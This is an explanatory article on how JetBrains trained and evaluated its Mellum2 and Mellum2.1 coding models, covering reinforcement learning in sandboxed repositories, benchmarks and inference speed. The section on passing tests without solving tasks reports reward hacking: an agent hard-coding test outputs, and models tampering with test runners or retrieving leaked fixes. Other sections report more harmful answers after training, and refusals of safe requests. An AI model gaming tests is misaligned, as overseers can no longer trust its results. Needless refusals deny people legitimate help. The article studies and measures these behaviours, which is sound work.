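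Reinforcement learning made the biggest difference in tool use. The score on BFCL v3 rose by 23 points, which put Mellum2 ahead of Qwen3.5 4B (64.1%) and close to the 9B model. On BFCL v4, which adds web search and memory tasks, the score rose from 31.8% to 44.2%. Kojic and colleagues see their BFCL v4 results as a sign that practice in calling functions also helps with unfamiliar agent tasks. But the BFCL v4 score is an average of five parts, three of which are the earlier function-calling tests, and the gain on BFCL v3 accounts for 4.6 points of the 12.4-point rise.

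The AIME result is based on 60 questions, so the 12-point improvement amounts to about seven more correct answers. Scores on the knowledge tests hardly changed during reinforcement learning. This is unsurprising, because this training can only strengthen answers the model already produces some of the time.

Mellum2's weakest result relative to other models was on GPQA Diamond, where it scored about half as high as Qwen3.5 9B. Kojic and colleagues attribute this to their decision to favour code over general knowledge, and they warn developers about using the model outside software. Their explanation is plausible but incomplete, because most of the gap appeared after pre-training. Mellum2 trailed Qwen3.5 4B by ten points on this test before post-training (31.3% to 41.4%) and by 36 points afterwards (40.9% to 76.8%).

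Part of the difference may come from how much the models write before answering. With a reasoning phase, Mellum2 improved from 40.9% to 57.6% on GPQA Diamond and from 37.2% to 69.9% on LiveCodeBench. Qwen3.5 9B gained only 1.5 and 4.6 points on the same benchmarks. Perhaps its direct answers already contain much of the working that JetBrains had penalised in Mellum2. Kojic and colleagues do not report answer lengths, which would help to settle this.

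None of these tests required the model to fix a bug in a real repository. JetBrains published Mellum2's SWE-bench Verified score only later, for comparison with Mellum2.1.

### More harmful answers after reinforcement learning

In three other tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged the model's answers. HarmBench measures the share of harmful answers to requests for harmful material, so a lower score is better. XSTest measures how often a model helps with safe requests, including ones that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. BS-Bench tests whether a model points out the false assumption in a question.

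| Test | Instruct, before RLVR | Instruct, after | Thinking, before RLVR | Thinking, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: harmful answers | 8.4% | 23.1% | 12.2% | 20.6% |
| XSTest: compliance with safe requests | 78.3% | 81.2% | 90.8% | 89.6% |
| BS-Bench: false premises detected | 24% | 18% | 14% | 15% |

The share of harmful answers from the Instruct model almost tripled during reinforcement learning, which was meant to make the model more capable. The fine-tuned version of Mellum2 had been the safest model in the comparison, but it lost that position during this stage. The final figure is not unusual for a model of this size. Both Qwen3.5 models gave harmful answers to about 20% of the requests, and Ministral 3 14B did so for 56.5%.

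Kojic and colleagues write that the increase is consistent with the known tendency of preference optimisation to weaken refusals. Preference optimisation trains a model to give answers that people, or a model standing in for them, prefer. JetBrains did not use it, and elsewhere in the document Kojic and colleagues explain why they chose scores from programs instead.

The practice tasks offer a better explanation. None of the six domains was about safety, so the model never gained anything by refusing. A refusal to solve a maths problem or write a function scores zero, like any other failure. JetBrains had also left out the penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, so nothing in the training preserved its earlier refusals. The Thinking model was trained under the same conditions, and its harmful answers also increased, by 8.4 points over 100 steps, compared with 14.7 points over 500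 steps for the Instruct model. This fits the explanation but does not prove it. Testing it would require a second run with safety tasks or the penalty added.

Reinforcement learning does not necessarily have this effect. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) presents RLVR as a way to improve a model's reasoning without making it less safe. That did not hold for Mellum2, and the choice of tasks and penalties probably matters more than the method.

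Kojic and colleagues describe the refusals of safe requests on XSTest as the counterpart of the HarmBench problem. Mellum2 Instruct scored 81.2%, the lowest of the six models, so it was still too cautious with some harmless requests. It had been even more cautious before reinforcement learning. The excessive refusals therefore came from fine-tuning, while the additional harmful answers came from reinforcement learning.

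In the Instruct model, harmful answers rose by 14.7 points, but compliance with safe requests rose by only 2.9 points. In the Thinking model, harmful answers increased while compliance with safe requests fell slightly. If training had simply made the models more willing to answer everything, the two rates would have risen together. Instead, both models became worse at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, or at least gained very little helpfulness as harmful answers increased.

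Kojic and colleagues suggest that the models scored poorly on BS-Bench because their training favoured compliance over disagreement. The Instruct model's drop from 24% to 18% during reinforcement learning is consistent with this, but the Thinking model's score rose by a point. Before reinforcement learning began, both models were already far below Qwen3.5 9B, which scored 61% without a reasoning phase. If training did teach them to accept false premises, it mostly did so before that stage. The weakness could matter in programming, where a developer may ask an agent to fix a function that does not exist or blame the wrong file for a bug.

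Kojic and colleagues list all three problems as future work. One possible remedy is to make safety one of the scored tasks. *Self-ReSET* (2026) describes a checker that scores a response 1 if it is safe and does not refuse without reason, and 0 otherwise. This scoring would penalize both the harmful answers on HarmBench and the needless refusals on XSTest.

### Practice that stopped short of real repositories

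Mellum2's fine-tuning data included examples of agents working in repositories, up to 131,072 tokens long, but its reinforcement learning did not include such work. The tool-use tasks in reinforcement learning consisted of choosing functions and managing office software, and were limited to ten turns and 16,384 tokens, an eighth of the length available in fine-tuning. A coding agent can easily exceed that token limit by reading several files and running the tests a few times, and some jobs take dozens of turns.

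The model had therefore imitated successful agents without learning from its own mistakes in a codebase. For instance, it had practiced recovering from an edit to the wrong file only if one of the examples contained that mistake. In October, JetBrains described reinforcement learning in this version as "a short final stage". Kojic and colleagues had already written in their May report that the next step was to train the model directly on software-engineering tasks in whole repositories.

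## Training in real code repositories

According to JetBrains, the biggest change in Mellum2.1 was that reinforcement learning grew from a short final stage into the main part of training. The company added practice tasks in mathematics, competitive programming, science, tool use and software engineering. In the software-engineering tasks, the model explored real repositories, edited files and checked its own changes, which it had not done in the June reinforcement learning.

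Each of these tasks needs an environment, a prepared copy of a project with its tools and tests. For every attempt, the training system starts a sandbox from that environment so the model can run commands without affecting anything else. Over the summer of 2026, JetBrains used thousands of environments and ran millions of sandboxes, including those for its many experiments on training methods and data. A single training run collected about half a million trajectories from 10,000 sandboxes running at once, according to AlternativeTo.

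### One task from start to finish

Alibaba and NVIDIA have described this kind of training in more detail than JetBrains did in October. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) is by the Alibaba team that develops the Qwen models, and NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* (2026) covers the family of training software that JetBrains used.

A task usually starts as a past change to a project's code. Suppose an app printed dates in the wrong format, and a contributor fixed the bug and added tests. The Qwen team's software separates the fix from the tests and restores the repository to its state before the fix. It packages the result in a container, an environment that starts out identical every time, and confirms that the tests fail on the old code and pass with the fix. The model receives the original bug report as its request.

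The training system then starts the container and passes the request to the model. The model searches for the code that prints dates, reads the results, opens a file, changes a line and runs the project's existing tests. NVIDIA allows up to 100 model calls per attempt, each followed by a command.

When the model stops, NVIDIA's system starts a second, clean copy of the container, applies the model's change there, and runs final tests that the model has never seen. Anything else the model installed or broke in the first container doesn't affect the result. If the tests pass, the attempt scores 1.

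The system runs several attempts at the same task because a learning rule like the one JetBrains used in June compares their scores. Training then changes the probabilities of only the tokens the model wrote, so the model doesn't learn to imitate the command output that is also in the trajectory.

### Longer attempts and fewer scores

The June run scored about two million responses, four times the number of trajectories in the new run, but each response was limited to 16,384 tokens. In Together AI's *coderforge preview*, which collects agent trajectories from three sets of repository tasks, the median length was about 38,000 tokens, and 1% of trajectories exceeded 91,000. The June limit would have cut off more than half of these trajectories, but nearly all would fit in the 131,072 tokens that Mellum2.1 can take in.

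Together AI's trajectories averaged about 41,000 tokens. At that length, half a million would contain about 20 billion tokens. The average maths answer near the end of the June run was probably under 1,000 tokens, so two million of them would contain less than 2 billion. These estimates are rough because JetBrains used a different model and tasks from Together AI, but they suggest that the new run processed around ten times as much text for a quarter as many scores.

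Most of the cost of a long attempt comes from reading. Each turn is a new request containing everything so far, so the model rereads the same files and test output. Across Together AI's 15.6 million requests, the model read 452 billion tokens and wrote 2.9 billion, an average of about 29,000 tokens per request and 186 per reply. Although the KV cache avoided recomputing about 90% of what the model read, reading still accounts for about $124,000 of the $130,000 total at the prices Together AI assumed.

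A long attempt also gives a weaker training signal. Suppose the model takes 40 turns, finds the right file, identifies the bug and then makes a small mistake in the last edit. The tests fail, and training lowers the probability of all 40 turns, including the good ones. These undeserved penalties average out over many attempts, but each attempt takes a lot of compute.

Training in real repositories gives the model practice that short tasks can't provide. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper from the cloud company Nebius, points out that a maths problem or a one-shot coding task gives the model no feedback while it works. In a repository, every command produces a result, such as an error message, and the next step depends on it. Mellum2.1 could therefore make its own mistakes in a codebase and learn which responses to them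 led to a working fix.

### Removing bad tasks

JetBrains combined public task collections with tasks it built itself. Public data often contains broken tests, answers that a program can't verify, and tasks that are too easy or impossible for the model. JetBrains filtered these problems out of every source before training.

If a test needs a website that no longer exists, every attempt fails, which wastes computing time and teaches the model nothing but does no harm. A test that fails at random is worse because two identical fixes can get different scores. Training then reinforces whatever else happened to differ between the two attempts, perhaps the order in which the model opened the files.

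Some tests run reliably but check the wrong thing. The Qwen team found tests that expected a typo from the original code, so a model that spelled the word correctly would fail. Other tests had nothing to do with the request. Some requests were only a few words long or referred to a private Slack discussion the model could not read. Training on tasks like these can penalize a correct solution.

Unverifiable answers cause similar problems in mathematics and science. If the answer key is wrong, or lists only one of several right answers, an attempt with sound reasoning can score zero, while one that reaches the listed answer through a mistake is rewarded.

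Tasks that are too easy or too hard waste time, because the June learning rule gets nothing from a group of attempts that all have the same result. If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance that all 16 attempts in a group pass or all fail is

p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶

If the model solves a task one time in five, the chance that all 16 attempts in a group fail is about 3%. That chance rises to 44% for a task it solves one time in 20, and to 85% for one it solves one time in 100. The figures are the same for all 16 succeeding on tasks the model fails that rarely. Either result wastes the group, which in a repository means 16 long attempts, so it helps to find these tasks beforehand.

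The right level of difficulty depends on the model. Many tasks that would teach a large model something are impossible for one with 2.5 billion active parameters, so JetBrains could not simply reuse a collection that another developer had filtered. But filtering tasks by what the model can do early in training also removes some that it could have learned from later.

A task can have a low success rate because it is defective rather than hard. When the Qwen team sorted tasks by how often a model solved them, the group it never solved contained far more defective tasks than the others. To distinguish defective tasks from hard ones, the team built a judge, a language model that explores the repository, runs commands and reads the tests. It assesses whether the request is clear and whether the tests match it. Measured against human ratings, the judge's F1 score, which accounts for both missed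 cases and false alarms, was 91% to 95% on clarity but only 75% to 81% on whether the tests matched the request. Mismatches can be hard to find because the judge has to work out what the tests cover.

Training on the filtered tasks improved an internal Qwen model's results on two related benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, but its results on SWE-bench Verified were about the same with and without the filter. Better filtering may therefore have helped Mellum2.1 in ways that its best-known score, on SWE-bench Verified, does not show.

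JetBrains had many repository tasks to choose from. Nebius' *Meet SWE-rebench-V2* presents a public collection of more than 32,000 tasks, each with a ready-made container, in 20 programming languages. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on an open-weight model from China, describes more than 10,000 environments from thousands of repositories. JetBrains used "thousands of environments" for a far smaller model, which is a similar order of magnitude.

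### Keeping the chips busy

The chips spend nearly all their time generating text in a maths task, but in a repository task the model often has to wait for a command to finish, and a project's tests can take minutes. Attempts also finish at very different times, since one may need ten commands and another a hundred.

In February 2026, NVIDIA was training on 16 tasks at a time with 32 attempts at each, using 512 containers. Each training step took at least 20 minutes, compared with about seven for other kinds of tasks. At that rate, half a million attempts would take about two weeks. JetBrains ran 10,000 sandboxes at once, almost 20 times as many, and each sandbox slot hosted about 50 attempts over the run. NVIDIA estimates that one task needs about one CPU core, so JetBrains would have needed roughly 10,000 cores in addition to the chips running the model.

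Starting a new container for every attempt is too slow at this scale. JetBrains' *IdeGYM*, an open-source system that manages environments for this kind of training, aims to reset each environment in under a second. It also gives each one its own files, processes and network so that agents can't interfere with each other. JetBrains' research division uses IdeGYM, but the company's description of it does not mention Mellum2.1.

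In June, JetBrains ran generation and training side by side to avoid leaving chips idle, with more machines generating than training. NVIDIA's NeMo RL library coordinated the two groups, and the Megatron-Bridge library handled the training calculations across many chips. JetBrains used both libraries again for Mellum2.1, on H200 chips and the newer B300, AlternativeTo reports.

With this arrangement, the parameters can change in the middle of an attempt. The KV cache then contains keys and values computed with the old parameters, so in June the generating machines recomputed the cache after every update. A finished attempt can also come from an older version of the model, and the older the version, the less the attempt reflects what the current model would do.

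Long attempts make this worse, because more updates can take place before they finish. In June, JetBrains limited the age of an attempt to two training steps. NVIDIA allows up to four in its regular training, but found that four was too many for repository tasks. A developer therefore can't fix slow environments just by adding sandboxes, because finished attempts get too old if the training machines don't keep pace. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)* specifies 512 chips for one stage of training the Nemotron 3 Super model, with half of them used for generation. Each step covers only 512 attempts, of up to 196,608 tokens each.

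### Passing the tests without solving the task

Tests check only part of what a developer wants. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns the reward, including reward hacking, where the model passes the tests without solving the problem.

The danger is greatest when the model can read the tests. *SpecBench* (2026) measures it by giving agents a description of a program to write and visible tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests then check the features in combination, as a real user would need them. A working program should pass both. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. In an extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, instead wrote 2,900 lines that looked up the right output for each test input.

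Hidden tests stop that kind of cheating because the model can't memorise inputs it has never seen. Running the final tests in a clean container also makes tampering with files in the first container much less useful. This matters for a model as small as Mellum2.1, given the SpecBench result.

Hidden tests can still be too weak. If the tests for the date bug only cover dates in April, a fix that fails in December earns the full reward. The tests also check only the finished change, so they pass a correct fix whether the model worked it out or found it somewhere. A public repository's later history and the project's GitHub page both contain the real fix. The Qwen team deleted later changes from the repositories and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it, but its model still tried a range of shortcuts. The table shows how often these appeared in the model's attempts at training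 tasks, and how many of the attempts passed.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting the code too closely to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing the change to suit the checker | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the software that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking for the fix outside the repository | 7.0% | 61.7% |
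| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with what the tests check | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Attempts involving most of these behaviours succeeded less often than average. The behaviours may still have helped, because a model may tamper mainly when a task is going badly. Retrieving a solution was rare, but it is the most worrying because those attempts passed 12 points more often than average. Reinforcement learning would therefore tend to make it more common.

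The Qwen team responded by monitoring whole trajectories for such behaviour, as well as filtering the tasks. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the rate solved properly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both are shares of the same tasks, the total solved fell from about 69% to 61%, so a developer looking only at the total would have concluded that the model had got worse.

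JetBrains rewarded Mellum2.1 only when hidden tests passed, and its filter for broken tests removes some opportunities for cheating. In describing the changes to its training, JetBrains doesn't mention monitoring how the model reached its solutions, or say whether it removed later changes from the repositories or blocked internet access. Mellum2.1 may therefore have learned some shortcuts. Because the weights are public, outside researchers could check by leaving the real fix in a repository's history and counting how often the model searches for it.

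## How well it codes

JetBrains spent the summer training the model in repositories, which made it much better at fixing bugs. Mellum2.1 Instruct scored twice as high as Mellum2 Instruct on SWE-bench Verified, though Qwen3.5 9B still scored higher. AlternativeTo reports the November results as ratios and rankings but doesn't give the scores.

| Type of work | Compared with | Mellum2.1 Instruct's result |
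|---|---|---|
| Fixing real projects (SWE-bench Verified) | Mellum2 Instruct | Twice as high |
| Fixing real projects (SWE-bench Verified) | Qwen3.5 9B | Lower |
| Tool use over several steps | Qwen3.5 9B | About equal |
| Code generation | Models of similar size | Highest |
| Agentic coding | Mellum2.1 Thinking | Slightly lower |
| Competition problems (LiveCodeBench, AIME) | Mellum2.1 Thinking | Lower |

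JetBrains had published a similar comparison for the Thinking model in October. The company tested Mellum2.1, Mellum2, Qwen3.5 9B and Google's small open model Gemma 4 E4B with the same evaluation setup. The Thinking model improved on Mellum2 in every area JetBrains listed, including mathematics and general knowledge, with the largest gain in agentic coding.

In June, Mellum2 Instruct already had the highest score in its group on EvalPlus, a code generation benchmark, 4.3 points ahead of Ministral 3 14B. EvalPlus has only 542 short problems, so chance can move a score by about two points. The lead was probably too large to be due to chance.

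The advance in tool use is clearer. In June, Mellum2 Instruct trailed Qwen3.5 9B by about four points on BFCL v3, a function-calling test. Mellum2.1 has now caught up with Qwen3.5 9B while using less than a third as many parameters per token. AlternativeTo doesn't name the test behind the new result, but JetBrains used BFCL again in October.

### One task from SWE-bench Verified

One of the benchmark's 500 tasks involves a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django checks each new username against a pattern that allows letters, digits and a few symbols. The pattern ended in `$`, which in Python matches the end of a text and also the position just before a final line break. Django therefore accepted usernames that ended with a line break. A user reported the bug and suggested ending the pattern with `\Z`, which matches only the very end.

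The model receives this report and a copy of Django from before the fix. It has to find the file and change the pattern, which appears there twice, once for usernames in unaccented Latin letters and once for usernames in any alphabet. According to the report, both need the change.

When the model has finished, the evaluation program runs the tests that Django's developers wrote for the real fix. The tests that use a username ending with a line break failed on the old code and now have to pass. The tests that passed before have to keep passing, so the model can't succeed by rejecting every username. There is no partial credit, so a model that corrects only one of the two patterns gets nothing for the task.

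According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, all 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, and people checked each one before it went into the benchmark. The reviewers estimated that about 90% of the tasks would each take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and the Django bug is one of the easy ones.

A score also depends on the program that runs the model, which controls what commands the model can use and how their output is shown to it. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its program in February 2026, and it uses only the 484 tasks that work reliably on its machines. A model that solved 150 tasks would score 30% out of 500 but 31% out of 484. The benchmark's maintainers avoid part of this problem by running every model with the same simple agent. They published new results in February 2026. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed these results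 because the companies had not measured their own models.

Although JetBrains tested its own model, its comparisons are more informative than putting a Mellum score next to Alibaba's published score for Qwen, because the two companies may have used different agents.

### How much a doubling is

Mellum2.1 Instruct solved about twice as many tasks as Mellum2 Instruct, so the size of the gain depends on how many the older model solved. If the older model solved 75 of the 500 tasks (15%), the new one solved about 150 (30%). If it solved only 25, the new one solved about 50 and still failed about 90% of the tasks.

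A different set of 500 similar tasks would give a slightly different score. The standard error, the usual measure of this variation, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. At a score of 30%, this gives √(0.3 × 0.7 / 500) ≈ 0.02, or about two percentage points. That is ten tasks.

If the share of tasks solved rose from 15% to 30%, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points, so the 15-point gain would be far too large to be chance. Even a rise from 5% to 10% would be three times its standard error. Chance could plausibly explain the gain only if Mellum2 solved fewer than about 12 tasks. The exact ratio is less certain, since 75 and 150 tasks solved would be consistent with a true improvement of 1.6 to 2.6 times.

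If two models both score around 30%, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points, so a lead of less than about six points (28 tasks) could easily be luck. The comparison is more precise than that figure suggests, because the calculation assumes the models worked on separate sets of tasks, when they worked on the same ones. For example, if Qwen3.5 9B solved 60 tasks that Mellum2.1 failed, and Mellum2.1 solved 30 that Qwen failed, Qwen would lead by six points with a standard error of only 1.9.

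AlternativeTo doesn't say how far Qwen leads on SWE-bench Verified, or how far the Thinking model leads in agentic coding. A two-point lead would mean very little in either case. JetBrains' *From Leaderboards to Model Profiles* (2026) also points out that two models that solve the same number of tasks in the same agent may have solved different ones.

### Where written-out reasoning helps

The Instruct model trails the Thinking model by more on some tasks than on others, as it did in June. The table compares Mellum2 Instruct's scores with those JetBrains lists for Mellum2 Thinking on the latter's download page.

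| Benchmark | Mellum2 Instruct | Mellum2 Thinking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 (competition programming) | 37.2% | 69.9% | 32.7 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 41.7% | 58.4% | 16.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 40.9% | 57.6% | 16.7 |
| MMLU-Redux (exam questions) | 78.1% | 86.2% | 8.1 |
| BFCL v3 (function calls over several turns) | 66.3% | 69.4% | 3.1 |
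| BFCL v4 (function calls, web search and memory) | 44.2% | 45.6% | 1.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 75.8% | 76.5% | 0.7 |

The gap on AIME is ten questions out of 60, so it is much less certain than the one on LiveCodeBench. Some of the difference may come from training, since JetBrains fine-tuned the Thinking model on more than three times as many tokens as the Instruct model. A model also has to learn to reason well before reasoning improves its answers. After fine-tuning alone, the Thinking model scored 20.0% on AIME, ten points below the Instruct model at the same stage. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to 58.4%.

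Reasoning helps because the network does the same limited amount of computation for every token. If the model writes down intermediate results, it can use them in later steps, so it has to do much less of the work in a single pass through the layers than if it answered directly.

Suppose a competition problem gives 200,000 numbers and asks how many pairs add up to a certain total. The obvious program checks every pair, which takes about 20 billion checks and far exceeds the time limit. A better program goes through the list once and keeps count of the numbers it has already read. A Thinking model can estimate how long the obvious method would take and reject it before writing any code. An Instruct model settles on a method within its first few lines, and on LiveCodeBench it can't run the program to find out whether that method is too slow.

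A coding agent can get many of its intermediate results by running commands. For the Django bug, it can search for "username", read the file, and run the check on a name that ends with a line break. The model can use each command's output in the next step, much as it would use its own written reasoning. If the first edit is wrong, an error message often shows why, and fixing the mistake takes only a few more turns.

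Running code also has limits, because the agent has no access to the hidden tests and must work out which cases they might cover. Overlooking a single case can make it fail the whole task, which may explain why the Thinking model keeps a small lead.

The lead may also be small because both versions, which have the same small network, fail the same difficult repairs whether or not they reason first. In that case, the result would be weak evidence of how much reasoning helps a larger model with repairs.

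### Criticisms of SWE-bench Verified

The Django report contains its own solution, so the model only has to find the file and apply the suggestion. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check by Aleithan and colleagues, who found that 32.67% of successful fixes had the solution in the bug report or its comments. Real bug reports often suggest a fix, so these tasks are fairly realistic, but they test editing more than diagnosis. Small models probably benefit most from the suggested fixes, because large models can more often find the fix without help.

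Models may also have seen the answers in training, since the 12 projects and their later fixes are public. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, models gave the correct file paths up to 76% of the time for the benchmark's projects and up to 53% of the time for other projects. Models can evidently often guess a path, but the difference suggests that they remember some of the benchmark's projects.

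When *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the tasks it identified as contaminated, the scores of the ten best submissions fell by up to 11.8% of their value, which would turn a score of 70% into about 62%. The relative drop was over 20% on tasks that take an engineer one to four hours and under 10% on shorter ones. *BenchChecker* concludes that models rely more on memory as bugs get harder. Mellum2.1 probably solves mostly short tasks, so its score should be less inflated than the leaders' scores.

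It is difficult to prove that a model memorised a particular fix. *Cross-Context Verification* proposes giving a model the same task in several separate sessions, on the theory that a memorised answer stays the same while a reasoned one varies. The method could wrongly suggest memorisation on the Django task, because almost any competent programmer would make the same small change.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain the doubling, because Mellum2 and Mellum2.1 share a network pre-trained on the same public code. The doubling would be suspect if the practice tasks JetBrains used over the summer included problems from the benchmark, or if practice made the model better at reproducing fixes from its training data. Memorisation is more likely to affect the comparison with Qwen3.5 9B, because Alibaba used different pre-training data, which may contain more or fewer of the answers.

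The most influential criticism of SWE-bench Verified came from OpenAI, which had published the benchmark in August 2024. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, dated 23 February 2026, OpenAI called it "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame for the remaining failures.

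OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these tasks had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. All the leading models it tested could also reproduce the original fix, or the exact details of the problem, for some tasks.

The audit implies that at least 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. Yet *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports that the best score had reached 97.00% by September 2026. A model with that score fails only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. A faulty test doesn't reject every correct solution, and a strong model may guess what the test requires. But if a test requires a detail that the bug report never mentions, remembering the original fix is an easy way to pass.

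Faulty tests probably affect Mellum2.1's ranking less. OpenAI looked for them among tasks that much stronger models often failed, and a small model would fail many of those tasks even with perfect tests.

SWE-bench Verified's choice of projects is a bigger limitation for JetBrains' customers, many of whom write Java or Kotlin. All 500 tasks are in Python, and more than half of the 2,294 tasks they were drawn from came from two projects, Django (850) and the mathematics library SymPy (386). A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can fix a bug in a large Java project. JetBrains tested Mellum2 on seven other languages in June, but only by asking for short functions.

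Benchmarks in other languages also have problems. *BenchChecker* found that removing contaminated tasks from Multi-SWE-bench, which includes Java, lowered the scores of the top ten submissions by up to 55.9%. Multi-SWE-bench's tasks are generally harder, and the submissions used older models.

### What developers of larger models use instead

Developers responded to these criticisms in different ways. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic kept using SWE-bench Verified with its Opus 4.7 model, but screened the tasks for signs of memorisation and excluded suspicious ones from its headline score. Microsoft AI (2026) gave a SWE-bench Pro score of 52.8% in the summary of its June report on the model MAI-Thinking-1. A month later, Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) presented an open-weight coding model with results on SWE-bench Pro and several newer tests.

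SWE-bench Pro soon had similar problems. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes an audit in which models had exploited leaked solutions and hidden information about the evaluation, and did "substantially worse" without them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and checks every fix in a clean container. The leading systems solve almost all the tasks in the new version too, so a separate set of hard tasks is needed to distinguish them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* still describes the full set as reliable for weaker models.

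The same reasoning supports using SWE-bench Verified for models like Mellum2.1. The testing company vals.ai has archived the benchmark because scores are close to the maximum, and *Beyond Passing Tests* calls it a "legacy anchor", useful mainly for comparison with earlier work. But a small model that doubled its score had plenty of room to improve. Comparing it with its predecessor under the same conditions is still informative, even if the score is a poor estimate of how often the model would succeed on unfamiliar code.

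Fresh tasks would give a better estimate, because a model can't have memorised a fix written after its training ended. The benchmarks SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live still add new tasks. Tasks newer than both models would also allow a fairer comparison with Qwen3.5 9B.

Other tests measure different kinds of work. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (late November 2026) compares eight models on five coding benchmarks, none of which is SWE-bench Verified or SWE-bench Pro. The rankings vary a lot between them. Grok 4.7 scored 73.4% on SWE-Atlas QA, which tests answering questions about a codebase, and came within four points of the best model, but it scored only 7.9% on SWE Marathon.

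JetBrains intends Mellum2.1 Instruct partly for answering questions about code, which SWE-Atlas QA would test more directly than SWE-bench Verified does. *SWE Atlas* found little sign of memorisation in its tasks, and even the successful solutions differed substantially from the original code. In four of 210 attempts, an agent searched GitHub for content that might have helped, and all four attempts failed.

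## How fast it is, and why

Mellum2.1 Instruct generates text faster than Qwen3.5 9B, though Qwen fixes more of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. According to AlternativeTo, Mellum is about 1.4 times as fast on a single request and up to 1.8 times as fast under load. Its multi-token prediction (MTP) head can speed up generation by up to 1.8 times, which is a separate figure from the comparison with Qwen. On agentic coding tasks, the Instruct model also writes about half as many tokens as the Thinking version.

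These numbers describe three different savings. The time a model spends writing during a task is

T = N × t / k

where N is the number of tokens it writes, t is the time for one pass through the network, and k is the average number of tokens it gets from each pass. Using few parameters per token reduces t, the MTP head increases k, and answering without written-out reasoning reduces N.

### The June measurements

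The most detailed speed figures are for Mellum2, which has the same network as Mellum2.1. Kojic and colleagues ran it on one H100 chip with vLLM, storing each parameter in 8 bits. They used the completion-style requests from the design trials, which averaged 2,304 input tokens and 256 output tokens.

Mellum2 generated 192 tokens per second when handling one request at a time. Qwen2.5-7B, the model whose speed JetBrains had set as its target, generated 193. In another test, the client sent requests back to back to keep the server fully busy. Mellum2's total throughput across all requests was 5,179 tokens per second, 21% higher than Qwen2.5-7B's and 79% higher than Qwen3-8B's, a newer Alibaba model.

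Throughput matters mostly to whoever pays for the server. If 50 requests shared those 5,179 tokens per second equally, each would get about 104, roughly half the single-request speed.

A model's parameter count is a poor guide to its speed under load. Qwen2.5-7B and the newer Qwen3-8B are both dense and similar in size, but under load Qwen2.5-7B completed 16.7 requests per second and Qwen3-8B only 11.3. Qwen3-8B has more layers and stores twice as many keys and values in each, so its KV cache takes up about 2.6 times as much memory per token.

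At the June launch, JetBrains advertised "more than 2x faster inference" than models of similar size. Neither comparison in the technical report reaches that figure.

The June results can't be compared directly with the later ones. In October, JetBrains used an H200, which has faster memory than an H100, and reported that Mellum2.1 served almost twice as many tokens as Qwen3.5 9B under heavy load. This is consistent with the November figure of up to 1.8 times. The difference between 1.21 times and 1.8 times does not mean that Mellum became faster, because the first figure is relative to Qwen2.5-7B and the second to Qwen3.5 9B.

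Software settings also affect speed. In *Hill-climbing Inkling 2 Mini inference on one RTX PRO 6000*, Rogge (2026) had a coding agent tune the software that ran Inkling 2 Mini, an open model with about 3 billion active parameters. Over 46 valid test runs, the speed for a single user rose from 136 to 190.6 tokens per second with no change of model or chip. That 40% gain is as large as Mellum2.1's single-request lead over Qwen3.5 9B.

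Tokens per second is also an imperfect measure for comparing model families. Mellum and Qwen have different vocabularies, so they may split the same function into different numbers of tokens.

### Why using 3.6 times fewer parameters gives only 1.4 times the speed

To write a token, the chip has to fetch the parameters it needs from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic it does with them. The tokens of a prompt are all available from the start, so the chip can use each parameter it fetches on many of them. When the model writes, it needs each token before it can begin the next, so the chip has to fetch the parameters again every time. In *Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting*, Bartlett (2026) measured both speeds for a model with 27 billion parameters on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. The model read a 4,100-token prompt at 1,540 tokens per second but wrote only about 44 per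 second.

The June measurements suggest that fetching parameters from memory accounts for a minor part of the running time on a data-centre chip. If it accounted for all of it, Mellum2.1, with 2.5 billion active parameters, would be 3.6 times as fast as Qwen3.5 9B, which has about 9 billion. An H100 can fetch up to about 3.35 terabytes per second. Mellum2 uses about 2.2 billion parameters per token, or 2.2 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so fetching them takes at least 0.7 milliseconds. Qwen2.5-7B uses about 7 gigabytes, which takes at least 2.1 milliseconds. Both models took 5.2 milliseconds per token, so the roughly 1.4 milliseconds Mellum2 saved on fetching were offset by extra time spent on other work.

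The chip probably spends much of the remaining time starting and finishing small programs. It runs a series of them, one after another, for each of the 28 layers, and each takes a minimum amount of time no matter how few parameters it uses. A mixture of experts needs extra programs to score the experts, pick eight and combine their outputs.

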